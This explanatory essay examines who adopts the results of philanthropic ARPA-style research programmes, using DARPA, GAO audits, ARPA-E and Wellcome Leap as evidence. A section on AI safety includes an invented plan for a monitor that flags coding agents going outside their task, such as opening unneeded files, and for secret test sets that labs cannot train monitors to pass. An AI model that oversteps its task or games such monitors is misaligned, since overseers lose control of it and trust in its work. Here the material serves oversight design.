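# Who takes up the results when a philanthropic ARPA-style research programme ends

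## Why a privately funded programme can end without a user for its results

An ARPA-style programme is a research programme of about three to five years with a measurable goal, run by a director with the authority to select, steer and stop projects. The name comes from the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, which the US Department of Defense set up in 1958. The US government has since copied the model for energy, intelligence and health, and some private foundations have followed. Wellcome, a British health charity, has put $635 million since 2020 into Wellcome Leap, a US non-profit built on the DARPA model.

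DARPA belongs to a department that buys equipment in very large quantities. A foundation has no such buyer behind it and cannot make a hospital, school or company use the results it funds. A programme can therefore meet its goal and close on time without anyone taking up its results.

### The ARPA model

Regina Dugan and Kaigham J. Gabriel ran DARPA under President Obama and later led Wellcome Leap. They describe the model in *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs* (2022), an essay in the policy journal Issues in Science and Technology. Every programme starts from an ambitious, testable goal, so that failure is visible. One Leap programme, for example, aims to grow human tissue so that nobody has to wait for an organ donor. Teams from several universities and companies work on parts of the problem at once, and the programme director (DARPA's term is programme manager) decides who does what.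 The director also judges each proposal by what it would add to the goal, instead of having a panel of peers rank them. In the agency's early years, a manager with a good idea had to convince two people before work began, his office director and the head of ARPA, according to an interview quoted in *Ideological and Policy Origins of the Internet, 1957-1969*.

Milestones let the director stop projects that aren't working. Leap uses contracts instead of grants. The two sides agree to attempt something in the first year, and Leap pays for the second and third years only if the attempt works. *People, Places & Things* (2026) describes how ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's version of DARPA, also pays in stages and manages its projects closely. The deadline adds pressure too, since, as Dugan and Gabriel point out, two weeks without progress use up 1% of a three-year programme.

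Much of the ingenuity in this design goes into starting quickly. By 2022 more than 80 institutions had signed Leap's standard funding agreement in advance, and Leap could have teams at work within 100 days of announcing a programme. The essay says little about what happens when a programme ends. It argues that a demonstration at a convincing enough scale changes minds. That may well be true, but a hospital director who is convinced still needs a supplier, a budget and somebody to train the staff.

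Leap has no central research facility, so its teams stay in their home institutions and turn to other projects when their contracts end. The programme director also moves on, and nobody is left on the payroll to repair the software or answer a manufacturer's questions. DARPA has this problem too. *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (2001), a Potomac Institute for Policy Studies study that DARPA commissioned, lists high turnover among programme managers as one of the things that make it harder to get a product into military use.

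### What defence procurement does for DARPA

DARPA had about 250 staff and 0.5% of the Defense Department's budget when Dugan and Gabriel wrote. Most of the department's money pays for salaries, fuel and upkeep, but a large part buys equipment. The armed services spend that part, which makes them a procurement customer, a body with a budget to buy what the research programme develops.

DARPA's research on stealth aircraft led to a plane that the Air Force bought. In the mid-1970s DARPA paid aircraft companies to work out how to build a plane that radar could barely detect. Lockheed won the contract to build two small demonstrators, code-named Have Blue, and the Air Force shared the cost. The first one flew in December 1977. Less than a year later the Air Force ordered a combat aircraft based on the design, the F-117. It eventually took delivery of 59 and supplied the pilots, hangars and maintenance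 crews. Because the Air Force had been helping to pay for the work from early on, DARPA did not have to persuade an outsider that such a plane was worth having.

The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies traced how DARPA's products of the 1990s reached the armed services. About 60% went straight to a service's acquisition organisation, which took over the funding. Another 30% went through a company that spent significant money of its own on development and then sold to the military. The remaining 10% went through a service's own laboratory for further work. A military service ultimately pays on all three routes, including the company route, which looks most like what a foundation could use. The percentages describe only products that reached the services, and the Institute did not try to document all the failures. It also counted a product as a success once a major development programme had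 adopted it, which can be years before any soldier uses it.

Many projects fail before adoption, even with a buyer in the same department. People in defence and venture investing call this problem the "valley of death", which *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) defines as the gap between the first funding for an early pilot and a programme at scale. To help projects cross this gap, the department can commission a prototype under an "other transaction" agreement, a contract outside the ordinary procurement regulations. If the company completes the prototype, the department can award it the production contract without a new competition. A company without that option may have to choose between waiting years to compete for the follow-on work and leaving the defence market. The Government Accountability Office,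 which audits federal agencies for Congress, has studied which DARPA projects cross the gap.

DARPA has a buyer with money, a need and a legal route to a contract, but this does not guarantee that its results will be used.

### What a foundation lacks

A foundation has no budget for routinely buying what its programme develops. Wellcome's $635 million can pay for a great deal once, but regular use needs somebody to pay every year, usually out of funds already committed to staff and existing suppliers. A foundation also lacks legal authority. A ministry can add a new screening test to its national programme, and a public insurer can agree to reimburse it, but a foundation can only publish the evidence and ask them to do so.

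A privately funded programme also has no operating organisation that needs the result. This may be the most serious lack, because a user's needs shape the research long before anyone signs an order. An air force knows how far its planes must fly and what its mechanics can repair in the field. A health charity that runs no hospitals has to learn such facts from people who have no particular reason to spend time teaching it.

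Government agencies outside defence share part of the problem. The US Department of Energy does not buy power stations for the national grid, so ARPA-E has to look elsewhere for someone to take up its results. *People, Places & Things* reports that conversations with ARPA-E's programme directors suggest agencies of this kind work mostly at levels 3 to 6 of the nine-level technology readiness scale, roughly from a proof of concept to a prototype tested in realistic conditions. That is well short of a finished product, so ARPA-E spends money and staff time on finding the next payer. The *Retrospective of the ARPA-E ALPHA fusion program* (2019) says each project team must put 5% of its award into technology transfer and outreach. Every focused programme also has a market adviser who works alongside the director. The *Retrospective of the ARPA-E BETHE-GAMOW-Era Fusion Programs and Project Cohorts*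 (2025) reports that, in the fusion programmes that followed ALPHA, this meant seeking investors and working out which early markets there might be for fusion energy, and at what cost.

ARPA-H, the health agency, is nearer to its users because it is in the same department as the body that runs Medicare and the regulator that approves drugs. Even so, *How ARPA-H's Use-Inspired Research Can Accelerate Progress in Health*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, describes close work with both as crucial to identifying users for the agency's products, and ARPA-H has a separate office for transition.

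Freedom from overseers helps a philanthropic programme choose and run its research, but it gives nobody a reason to buy the results. It also cuts the programme off from a government department that might have been the customer. Dugan and Gabriel stress that philanthropy can work across borders and ignore election cycles, whereas government ARPAs have suffered badly from interference. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, staffed its own ARPA with former DARPA managers but never let them operate independently.

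### The question from the 2022 forum

In autumn 2022, Issues in Science and Technology published invited replies to Dugan and Gabriel as *A New Model for Philanthropy?* One respondent, an MIT lecturer who has written on DARPA, worried that few foundations could match the $3.8 billion DARPA spends each year, though he thought ARPA-E had shown that a tenth of that can produce important progress. He also noted that countries copying the model have had trouble linking their agencies to the scale-up that must follow a prototype.

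Another respondent asked more directly, "What takes the place of Defense Department procurement for other ARPAs?" He describes himself as a former chief executive and senior technology executive at companies such as Xerox PARC, Sun Microsystems and Google. He is very probably Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, whose career as described in the World Economic Forum profile *Eric Schmidt* matches that description. He argued that the department's purchases often create a market for what DARPA has developed, and asked whether ordinary market forces would do the same for other ARPAs or whether their results would get stuck between the laboratory and the market.

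His suggestion rests on the distinction economists make between "technology push" and "demand pull". A research programme, however well run, is push, because it pays for research in the hope that somebody will want the result. Under demand pull, a funder promises money to whoever delivers a product that works, which gives companies a reason to finish the development themselves.

The respondent's example was the mRNA vaccine. By Dugan and Gabriel's account, a DARPA programme manager named Dan Wattendorf proposed in 2010 that injecting mRNA into the body might cut vaccine development from years to months. Many scientists said there was no evidence it would work, but DARPA funded it anyway, and the participants included Moderna, then a start-up with a handful of people. The large orders came a decade later, under Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in 2020 in response to Covid-19.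 D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues put its size at $18 billion in *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. Moderna received nearly $1 billion in further research money from a federal biomedical agency, which was still push funding. The pull came from purchase contracts. *Analysing the Launch of COVID-19 Vaccine National Rollouts* reports that by early February 2021 the government had deals for 300 million doses of each of the two mRNA vaccines, one from Moderna and the other from Pfizer and BioNTech. The forum respondent calls this an advance market commitment, meaning a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if it is developed and meets a specification.

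The example supports his distinction, but it offers foundations limited reassurance. The buyer was a government in an emergency, with a budget about 28 times what Wellcome has put into Leap in total. The wait lasted ten years, two or three times the length of an ARPA-style programme, and a company with investors had to keep the work going in the meantime. The account of DARPA's part comes from the people who approved the programme. The purchase contracts paid Pfizer and BioNTech as readily as Moderna, because a buyer who promises to purchase a product will pay whoever can deliver it, whether or not the original funder backed them.

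John Paschkewitz and Dan Patt argued in 2023 that the United States has enough organisations doing research with a use in mind and should work on spreading innovations instead, according to a reply to their essay in *What the Energy Transition Means for Jobs* (Issues in Science and Technology). If they are right, a foundation that starts another research programme without a plan for its end is adding research capacity where there is already enough.

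### What counts as an adoption gap

An adopter is an organisation that puts a result into regular use and pays for that use after the programme has ended. A clinic that tries a device only while the foundation pays for it has therefore not adopted it. A handover is the transfer of a result, with the knowledge, rights and people needed to use it, from the programme to another organisation. An adoption gap exists when a programme produces a usable result that no adopter takes up.

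Two other endings can look similar from outside. Sometimes the research fails, which is expected under this model. A Leap project that stops after its first year because the idea did not work leaves nothing to adopt, so looking harder for users would waste money. In other cases, the result is knowledge that anyone can use once the paper is published, and other researchers build on it without a formal handover.

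Leap's programme on the first 1,000 days of life has produced results that fall into different categories. One is evidence that microbes in an infant's gut affect brain development, which other scientists can take up by reading it. The programme has also built instrumented playrooms that could screen young children for weak executive function, the set of skills behind controlling emotion and switching attention. The playrooms need a manufacturer, rooms, trained staff and a health or education budget. Wellcome wants the programme's tools to be available to caregivers by 2030 and says that work is under way to prepare for this, but it names nobody who has agreed to pay. The outcome will be an adoption gap if the playrooms prove accurate but nobody pays for them, or a failed experiment if they screen badly.

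Wellcome's test of success for Leap is looser than the definition used here. Among other things, it hopes that by 2030 breakthroughs "are picked up for further funding, development or commercialisation". Further funding may come from a successor funder, meaning a foundation, public fund or investor that pays for the next stage without being the final user. This allows work on a result to continue, as investors did for Moderna, but the result still needs an adopter.

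### The AI safety case

Philanthropy pays for much of the research on making advanced AI safe. The funders include Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric Schmidt, who co-chairs its AI2050 programme. Much of this money goes out as ordinary grants and only some of it through anything like an ARPA-style programme, but in both cases the funding can end without a user for the results.

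The work produces tests of what a model can do or tends to do, software for running those tests, methods for training or monitoring models, and findings about how models behave. Findings can often spread through publication alone, but the other results usually need a handover. A test becomes outdated as models improve unless somebody maintains it, and a monitoring method that worked on a small public model has to be rebuilt for a large commercial one.

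The results have few expected users. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, control how those models are trained and what safeguards surround them, so a new training method protects nobody until a lab uses it. Safety institutes, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute that test advanced models and study their risks, need good tests and have public money to run them. Both employ their own researchers, who may prefer to build a tool themselves. Labs take up outside work, for example through published papers and contracts with outside testers, but a foundation that has paid for a better test generally cannot require any lab to run it.

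## Finding an adopter before the programme starts

The director of a privately funded programme has to find an organisation that wants its results. The director should start looking before the first research contract, while the goal and the design can still change. The director needs to know which organisation would use the result, who there would make the decision, which budget the money would come from, and what evidence the decision-maker would want to see.

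### Organisation, person, budget and evidence

The organisation is the easiest of these to name, but naming it achieves little by itself. The US Defense Department's Rapid Innovation Program pays companies, most of them small, up to $3 million over two years to finish technology that the armed forces might use. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined all 52 projects due to finish by July 2014. According to GAO's *DOD Rapid Innovation Program* (2015), all of them had identified an acquisition programme or a potential user at the start. Of the 44 that had finished, 12 had shown that their technology worked but still had no committed user. These 12 were adoption gaps at that point, though some may have found a user later.

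Projects often lacked the money for adoption. One Navy project produced a filter that removes interference from certain military radios. A user wanted it, but officials could not get it into the 2015 or 2016 budget and had applied again for 2017. Other projects lost their users when the missions in Iraq and Afghanistan wound down. A director who asks early which budget would pay for adoption, and when the organisation sets that budget, at least learns how long the wait might be.

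A programme also needs the name of a person, because one department's interest in a result does not commit another department to adopting it. A hospital's head of research may be keen on a new scanner that the manager of the equipment budget has never heard of. That manager may also want evidence that the research team would not think to produce. Some of the Rapid Innovation projects stalled because they needed more testing or, in the case of software, a security accreditation. A team that learns of such a requirement in its first month can plan for it, but by the last month the money has probably run out.

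The Defense Department records all this in a standard document called a technology transition agreement. GAO's *Defense Technology Development* (2013) describes the version used by one scheme for demonstrating new equipment. That version covers the need, the proposed solution, the intended recipient and its requirements, how the technology will fit into existing systems, the business case, the risks, the cost and schedule, and contacts. The agreement is made in good faith, and the user can withdraw if the developers miss the agreed cost, date or performance. A foundation could copy nearly all of it. The scheme also requires co-funding for at least half of a project, which is a better sign of interest than a letter of support.

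### What GAO found in ten DARPA programmes

DARPA's own programmes are closer to what a foundation would run, because they start from ideas that may not work at all. GAO's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (November 2015), a study of how DARPA's results reach users, covers the 150 programmes that the agency successfully completed in fiscal years 2010 to 2014.

GAO could not say what share of the 150 programmes had found a user, because DARPA defined and assessed its outcomes inconsistently. The Defense Department had no standard definition of a transition, so each agency could choose its own. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015), a news report on the study, gives the example of a programme to keep algae and barnacles off ships' hulls. DARPA counted it as a transition because the work had gone on to further development, but GAO did not because the programme's funding had been terminated.

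Instead of a rate, GAO took a random sample of 10 programmes and went through their documents to see what had helped. It found four factors behind successful transition:

- military or commercial demand for the planned technology;
- a link to a research area in which DARPA had a sustained interest;
- collaboration with transition partners, such as potential federal buyers or research institutions;
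- achievement of clearly defined technical goals.

GAO judged demand and sustained interest to be the most important factors. Both were generally evident when a programme started, while collaboration and technical success appeared only once the work was under way.

A director can check demand before spending anything. Sustained interest is harder for a foundation to copy. DARPA has returned to some fields for decades, and a new programme in one of them probably inherits trained researchers and officials who already know what the work is for. A foundation entering a field for the first time has none of that, although it can choose a field that other funders have already developed.

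Ten cases can show how a result reached a user and which obstacles came up, but not a reliable success rate. If five programmes in a random sample of ten succeed, the true rate for the whole portfolio could plausibly lie between about 20% and 80%. Ten cases also cannot separate four factors from one another. A buyer who wants a technology is more likely to join the work, so collaboration may be a result of demand. The last factor is nearly the same as the research having worked, and without that there would be little to hand over.

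Hindsight is also a risk, because an auditor who knows that a programme ended well may more easily see demand at its beginning, even in documents from the time. All 150 programmes had finished successfully, so the sample leaves out any that DARPA abandoned. The factors are still worth using as a checklist, since the first two are easy to check. A director who cannot find anyone who wants the result has reason to keep looking or to change the goal, though this does not prove that the programme will fail.

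### Why the higher rates from other schemes do not carry over

A foundation's first programme is unlikely to come close to the success rates that other parts of the Defense Department report. GAO's 2013 review covered 20 schemes for moving technology to military users, which together had committed about $7.9 billion over three years. Those that kept figures reported that between 56% and 86% of their projects had made the transition, with an average above 70%.

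Most of these schemes choose technology that is already fairly mature. The department generally expects a technology to reach level 6 on the nine-level readiness scale, a tested prototype, before it enters a new acquisition programme. Many of the schemes ask for level 6 when a project starts. ARPA-E works mostly at levels 3 to 6, so an ARPA-style programme tends to end about where these schemes begin, and their figures cover only the last part of the path from research to adoption.

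The earlier part can also fail, so the success rates of the two parts have to be multiplied. If half of a foundation's programmes reached level 6 and 70% of those found a user, the overall success rate would be 35%, and that assumes somebody pays for the stage in between. The length of the wait also matters, because a user who wants something today is fairly likely to want it in two years, but much may change in the eight or ten years that a radical idea can need.

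The Navy's largest scheme, Future Naval Capabilities, is the closest of the 20 to the ARPA model. It accepts technology from level 3, runs projects for three to five years and delivers them to Navy acquisition programmes. It reported a transition rate of 86%. Unusually, the Navy also tracked products after delivery. Of the 155 delivered between 2006 and 2011, 21% had reached the fleet, 35% were still with the acquisition programmes and 44% had failed to deploy, so at most 56% could end up in use. The obstacles the Navy recorded included users losing interest and a lack of money.

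GAO checked the Rapid Innovation Program's projects itself and found that 22 of the 44 finished ones had made the transition, meaning that the technology had gone to an acquisition programme, another military user or a main defence contractor, or had become a commercial product. About half of the projects GAO reviewed had started below technology readiness level 6, the minimum officials wanted. GAO warned that it was too early to judge the programme as a whole.

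A later survey covered far more projects. TechLink's *Defense Rapid Innovation Fund, Assessment of Program Effectiveness* (2020) reports on 670 awards made under the same scheme, which had by then changed its name. Recipients said that 31% of the projects had reached military use and that they expected another 26% to do so. TechLink, which helps companies work with the Defense Department, carried out the survey for the department, and recipients were reporting on their own projects, so the expected 26% is best read as a hope. The 31% is firmer and is well below GAO's 50%, partly because TechLink counted only military use.

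The services also chose projects differently. The Air Force and the Navy largely asked the people who buy equipment what they needed, while the Army relied mainly on its scientists for the first three years. Fifteen of the 25 finished Air Force and Navy projects made the transition, compared with three of the Army's ten. An Army official thought the choice of topics might partly explain why fewer Army projects had funding from a user. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a project is more likely to make the transition if the eventual buyer helped to set the problem.

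### Should a programme need an adopter before it starts?

GAO concluded that DARPA paid too little attention to what happens after a programme ends. DARPA left transition to its programme managers, gave them little training in it, and did not regularly discuss their transition strategies when it reviewed their progress. It had also mostly stayed out of the Defense Department's transition schemes because, it said, their requirements were hard to meet within three to five years. GAO recommended that DARPA assess each programme's transition strategy at the milestone reviews where it already judged scientific and technical progress.

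The Defense Department declined GAO's recommendation. Its representative Stephen Welby replied that transition was already a "key focus" for DARPA, as Nextgov reported, and that several of GAO's findings misdescribed how the agency worked. In August 2016 an assistant secretary of defense added that DARPA's director discussed transition from a programme's first briefing onwards, and that a dedicated office had been helping programme managers since 2013. DARPA later moved that help into the director's staff. In June 2018 it confirmed that it planned no further action, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. The department also refused to set a target rate for the Rapid Innovation Program, saying a target would reduce flexibility.

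The disagreement was narrower than it may seem, because GAO wanted a regular review of the plan and did not ask DARPA to turn down programmes that had no buyer. A foundation could go further and refuse to start a programme until an adopter has signed up. The main objection is that this rule favours incremental research, because organisations set aside money for problems they already know about.

This objection has considerable merit. Neil McElroy, the defence secretary who proposed DARPA, wanted an agency to ensure that "no important thing remains undone because it does not fit somebody's mission". The Potomac Institute for Policy Studies found that DARPA's pursuit of radical innovation often leads to products that are hard to hand over, and that solutions to national problems are harder to place than solutions for a single customer. A rule that rewards an easy handover would therefore tend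 to screen out the work DARPA exists to do. In 2010, for example, it would have been very hard to find a health ministry willing to commit to buying an mRNA vaccine. Users also change their minds. Air Force officials told GAO that some of their projects went unfinished because the commands they were meant for had changed their priorities.

Yet DARPA's programmes are not incremental, and GAO found that those that succeeded generally had evident demand from the start. The Air Force shared the cost of the first stealth demonstrators, which were as radical as anything DARPA has paid for. In the Potomac Institute's ratings, products that reached the armed services through a company that had put its own money into the work had the greatest impact on average. This is weak evidence, because companies may have picked the most promising products, but it does not suggest that partners with money at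 stake back only minor improvements.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the director separates the problem from the method. An air force can want a plane that radar cannot see long before anyone knows how to build one. Health ministries would have welcomed faster vaccines in 2010, whatever they thought of mRNA. A director can ask a future user what problem needs solving and what proof would be convincing, and still choose an approach that the user thinks unlikely to work. Demanding a signed promise to buy a particular technology would probably produce a list of modest improvements instead. The objection still applies to inventions that create a need nobody has yet felt. A foundation that wants to pay for those should accept that it may have to look for a user later.

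Future Naval Capabilities offers a workable compromise, in which the user commits a little more at each stage. GAO says the first agreement contains a basic project description, initial criteria for success, a rough idea of how the technology would fit into existing systems and a likely source of money. Later agreements add detail, and the last one commits the funds. Both sides review the agreement every year. Staged agreements don't guarantee adoption, since 44% of the programme's delivered products still failed to deploy, but the yearly review gives the director a regular chance to find out if a user has lost interest.

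### Who does the looking

Many good programme directors lack the time or temperament to find a future user. Speculative Technologies, a non-profit that runs research programmes on the ARPA model, has proposed giving this task to a separate transition manager. In the job description, it calls transition a key weakness of the ARPA model outside certain fields such as healthcare. Technologies fail to move from one organisation to another for many reasons, but it thinks the most common is that the researchers have built something nobody wants.

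The transition manager presses the programme director on two questions: "who cares?" and "what happens after the program ends?" The first question is about who will care, or ought to, once the programme is complete, and in what serious setting somebody would use the technology. The answers matter early because small design choices can decide whether a technology will work with existing equipment or be useful in a first application, and changing those choices in the third year is expensive.

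The transition manager spends most of the job talking to decision-makers in large companies, government bodies and foundations. The manager builds relationships with them and tries to work out what they need, including things they do not say outright. The work resembles a start-up's search for its first customers and involves a lot of rejection. Speculative Technologies thinks it is a full-time job, partly because many programme directors arrive without these skills and partly because a second person will challenge the director's favourite answer. A director who has worked for the kind of organisation that would use the result may not need the help.

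Starting early also helps the adopter. A large organisation needs time to understand an unfamiliar technology, and may want specific proof that no outsider could have guessed it would need. Speculative Technologies also warns that research teams which decide to become companies at the end of a project will often fail. This applies to the start-ups that ARPA-E helps to find investors.

These arguments come from an employer describing a vacancy, and they rest more on experience than on measurement. But they fit GAO's findings about DARPA, where the same person had to run the research and find a user for it, with little training for the second task. A full-time post may cost too much for a foundation with a single small programme. One transition manager could serve several directors, as Speculative Technologies intended.

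The UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) includes a similar idea in its funding principles. It accepts that no single project can guarantee widespread impact, but says it can improve the odds by designing and funding programmes in ways that align research with "viable paths to deployment" and reduce the barriers to scale. The principle is sound, but a director still has to specify who will adopt the results, when, and with how much money.

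### An adopter plan for an invented project

In this invented example, a foundation wants to spend $9 million over three years on a monitor for AI coding agents, which are systems that write and run software for hours with little supervision. The monitor would read the log of everything an agent does and raise an alarm if the agent went outside its task, for example by opening files it had no reason to touch. The researchers propose a simple goal of catching 95% of such violations on a public set of examples.

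The director first looks for a user, most likely a frontier lab that already runs thousands of coding agents on its own work. The lab's head of agent security, who has an annual budget for software and staff, would decide whether to use the monitor. The director asks what would persuade her, and she talks mostly about false alarms.

Her agents run 20,000 sessions a day. Someone has to review every alarm, which takes about 15 minutes, and she can pay for two reviewers working seven hours each. Together they can review 56 alarms a day, or just under three for every 1,000 sessions. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate might look respectable in a research paper, but it would produce 200 false alarms a day and need about seven reviewers, so she would switch it off within a week.

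She has two more conditions. The logs cannot leave the lab's computers, so the monitor has to run there. The lab also replaces its models every few months, so the monitor must work on a model that the researchers have never seen. The director rewrites the goal before inviting proposals. The monitor must now catch 80% of planted violations, with no more than two false alarms per 1,000 sessions, on two successive models and inside the lab's systems. This is harder research than the original proposal, although the target for catching violations is lower.

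The director also speaks to a safety institute, in case the lab loses interest. The institute has no agents to monitor on that scale, but it would like a set of planted violations to test the monitors that labs build. The set would need to be secret so that labs couldn't train their monitors to pass. Keeping it secret takes almost no effort if the researchers start in the first month, but is impossible once they have published it.

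The plan asks for a little more from the lab at each stage, much as the Navy's agreements do.

| Date | What the director needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first contract | The head of agent security puts her conditions in writing and names a likely budget | The director delays the start by up to three months and approaches other labs |
| Month 12 | The lab runs an early version on a sample of its own logs | The director pays for no further work on fitting the monitor to that lab's systems |
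| Month 24 | The lab assigns an engineer and puts the running costs into next year's budget | The director stops the monitor, unless the lab gives a date for a decision |
| Month 30 | The monitor runs alongside the lab's existing checks, with the lab's staff handling the alarms | The director keeps the last payment for repairs and training until the trial begins |

If the head of agent security leaves between these dates, the director has two months to find out whether her successor accepts the same conditions. If the lab starts to build its own monitor in that time, the director asks whether the lab would want it tested independently. If so, most of the remaining money moves to the planted violations, which both the lab and the institute could use.

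If the best version at month 12 still raises 10 false alarms per 1,000 sessions and the rate has hardly fallen in six months, the director stops work on the monitor. Talking to labs would not help, because there is no usable result to hand over.

The hardest decision comes at month 24, when the monitor works and the lab is friendly but has not committed money. The director can borrow a scorecard from the defence demonstration scheme that GAO described. A project is green if the user has funded the technology or scheduled the money, yellow if the two sides are still negotiating with only part of the money or none, and red if nothing has happened or nobody can tell whether anything will. Friendly emails alone would be rated red. If the lab says it will settle its budget in four months, the director can slow the spending and wait. If the lab gives no date and no other lab will commit, the director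 ends the engineering work, gives the planted violations to the institute if it has agreed to maintain them, publishes the method, and keeps the unspent $3 million for another programme.

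## Handing results to companies

Some results need a company because somebody has to manufacture, sell and repair them. A health service may want a new blood test, but it will rarely build the machine that runs it. The health service is the adopter and the company is its supplier, so a company that has raised money to develop a result but has no customers yet has not closed the adoption gap.

### Three routes

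The research team can start a company, an existing firm can license the results, or a firm can buy the team or its company.

Researchers who start a company usually have to negotiate a licence to their own invention before they can raise much money, because patents on university research generally belong to the university unless the funder's contract sets different terms. The university often grants exclusive rights in return for shares or a percentage of sales. The data need a separate agreement, and if they come from patients, the consent forms may rule out commercial use. Investors pay for the next stage. Companies most often stall after their first working prototypes, when they need a much larger sum for a factory or a clinical trial and still have little income.

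Licensing the results to an existing firm avoids the need to start a company. The university keeps the patents, and the firm gets the right to use them and any data the licence covers, perhaps only in one country or for one purpose. The firm pays for development and owes a royalty if the product sells. It also needs some of the researchers' time, since a patent rarely contains everything needed to manufacture the product. Development tends to stop inside the firm, because the manager who wanted the invention moves to another job or the new product would compete with one the firm already sells. An ordinary licence may give nobody outside the firm the power to make it continue.

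A firm that buys a start-up gets whatever patents, licences and data the start-up holds, although the university may have a right to approve the new owner. If the firm only hires the researchers, it gets their knowledge but not the patents. Either way, the firm pays for the next stage, and the work stops if the firm mainly wanted the people or loses interest in the product.

A purchase can also be a sign of trouble. David Danielson, an investor who was ARPA-E's first programme director, argues in Physics Today's *ARPA–E can’t reach the promised land alone* (2020) that most are. He says founders who give up can usually find someone to buy the technology for far less than they and their investors spent on it.

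### What happened to ARPA-E's first start-ups

ARPA-E is the closest public equivalent to a foundation with a research programme, because neither has a procurement customer. But ARPA-E has advantages that foundations lack, such as a regular budget from Congress and a sister office that lends to energy companies, so a foundation should probably expect somewhat worse results.

The best quantitative test comes from Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues, in *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, published in Nature Energy in 2020. They followed 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010, the first year of its awards. The full dataset contained 1,287 US clean-technology companies, all five years old or younger at the time, in four groups:

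- the 25 start-ups with ARPA-E awards;
- start-ups that ARPA-E had turned down but publicly "encouraged", which suggests that it thought well of them;
- start-ups with grants from the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy (EERE), a more conventional funder in the same department;
- other clean-technology start-ups.

A simple comparison would have favoured ARPA-E, because 56% of its start-ups had venture capital before 2010, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants. Goldstein and colleagues therefore adjusted for each company's age, branch of technology, and earlier patents and venture capital. They also repeated the analysis on 238 companies, comparing ARPA-E's start-ups only with companies that were similar in those respects.

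The table gives the results for these 238 companies, converted from the study's regression coefficients. A value of 1.0 means the same result as the other clean-technology start-ups. An asterisk marks a difference that would arise by chance less than one time in 20.

| Outcome | ARPA-E start-ups | Rejected applicants | EERE start-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of patenting, 2011–14 | 2.2* | 0.6 | 0.8 |
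| Venture capital raised, 2011–17 | 1.9 | 0.1* | 1.8* |
| Odds of a sale or a stock market listing | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Odds of survival to December 2019 | 1.4 | 0.3* | 0.8 |

The ARPA-E start-ups filed successful patent applications at about twice the expected rate (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times). The rejected applicants showed no such increase, so the kind of company that applies to ARPA-E does not explain the result. The EERE start-ups, which also had government money, showed no such increase either.

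The ARPA-E start-ups had no clear business advantage over similar companies, though the data don't rule one out. The estimate for venture capital is almost the same for ARPA-E as for EERE, but with only 25 companies its plausible range runs from 0.7 to 5.1 times. That range is consistent with either no benefit or a very large one, and according to the study, the result is tentative.

The rejected applicants raised about a tenth as much venture capital as other start-ups. One explanation is that ARPA-E attracts unusually risky companies and that its money and advice help the winners catch up. Another is that its directors choose well. Earlier research on the agency found that directors relied more on their own judgement than on reviewers' scores when making funding decisions, and they may notice strengths in a team that no dataset records. An observational study cannot tell these explanations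 apart. ARPA-E could do so by drawing lots among applicants it rates about equally, but it does not make awards that way.

The patent result is also weak because organisations can easily file more patents when a funder wants them. Start-ups had a reason to do so, since ARPA-E celebrates patents as a product of its work and its directors can change or end a project. Norman Augustine, who chaired the committee whose report urged ARPA-E's creation, told Physics Today that some organisations file four or five patents where one would do, to impress a funder or a boss.

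ARPA-E objected that the study left out companies that grew from university research it had funded. One of these was QuantumScape, a battery company with roots at Stanford, which was about to go public at an expected value of $3.3 billion. By Danielson's count, adding these companies, a corporate spin-off and some missed investments would nearly double the $984 million of venture capital in the study. Goldstein replied that she had included only companies that already existed at the time of the award, to compare similar companies.

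Her choice suited her question, which was how a company fares after an award. A foundation that mostly funds university teams wants to know how often a project leads to a good company. It can't learn that from the study, or from a list of famous successes, which leaves out the university projects that never produced a company.

Investors' expectations help explain why more patents did not bring clearly better business results. Investment firms told GAO that they "generally do not fund projects that rely on unproven technologies", and one large company said it required a return of at least 20% a year. Arunava Majumdar, ARPA-E's first director, said venture investors could make six times their money in five years from software, or about 43% a year. More than half of the companies in the study were manufacturers, and a battery factory can rarely match that. Majumdar added that creating businesses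 was never ARPA-E's job and that the government should fix the lack of money for later stages.

### Technology-to-market plans and SCALEUP

ARPA-E's technology-to-market advisers nonetheless help each team prepare a "handoff strategy" (ARPA-E, 2024). The aim is to have partners ready to pay for the next stage when the award ends.

The 2010 start-ups already had some help of this sort, since commercial assistance was one of the differences between ARPA-E and EERE at the time. Their results suggest that advice alone was not enough, at least in the form it took then. Advisers could tell a start-up what an investor wanted, but a company that needed $20 million for a production line still had to raise the money.

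In September 2020, the month Goldstein's study appeared, ARPA-E announced the first awards under SCALEUP, a scheme that gives past recipients money to build and test at a larger scale. Natron Energy received $19.9 million for sodium-ion batteries, and Bridger Photonics received $4.6 million for detecting methane leaks from the air. A second batch included $10 million for Sila Nanotechnologies, which makes battery materials, and nearly $8.6 million for Switched Source, which makes equipment for power networks, according to Energy-Storage.news' *US$47m funding from US Department of Energy for disruptive tech*. St. John reported in *ARPA-E’s new focus* that within nine months ten companies had won a total of $70 million.

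The scheme was meant to help companies raise still larger sums. Natron's chief executive said in 2021 that the award would let his company copy its first assembly line. If the copy ran reliably and each battery cost what he expected, he said, he could justify asking for private capital or loans to build a factory with up to 20 such lines, which he hoped to do within 18 months. The Department of Energy's loan office, which had about $40 billion to lend, was talking to SCALEUP companies about how they might qualify.

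The evidence on whether this worked is mixed and fairly limited. When the U.S. Department of Energy announced a third round of SCALEUP awards, worth over $63 million, in June 2024, it cited successes from the first. With the scheme's support, Natron had just begun commercial-scale production in Holland, Michigan, but it closed in 2025. LongPath Technologies, whose lasers detect methane leaks from nearly a mile away, had a conditional commitment from the department's loan office for $189 million, but the loan still depended on the company meeting the office's conditions.

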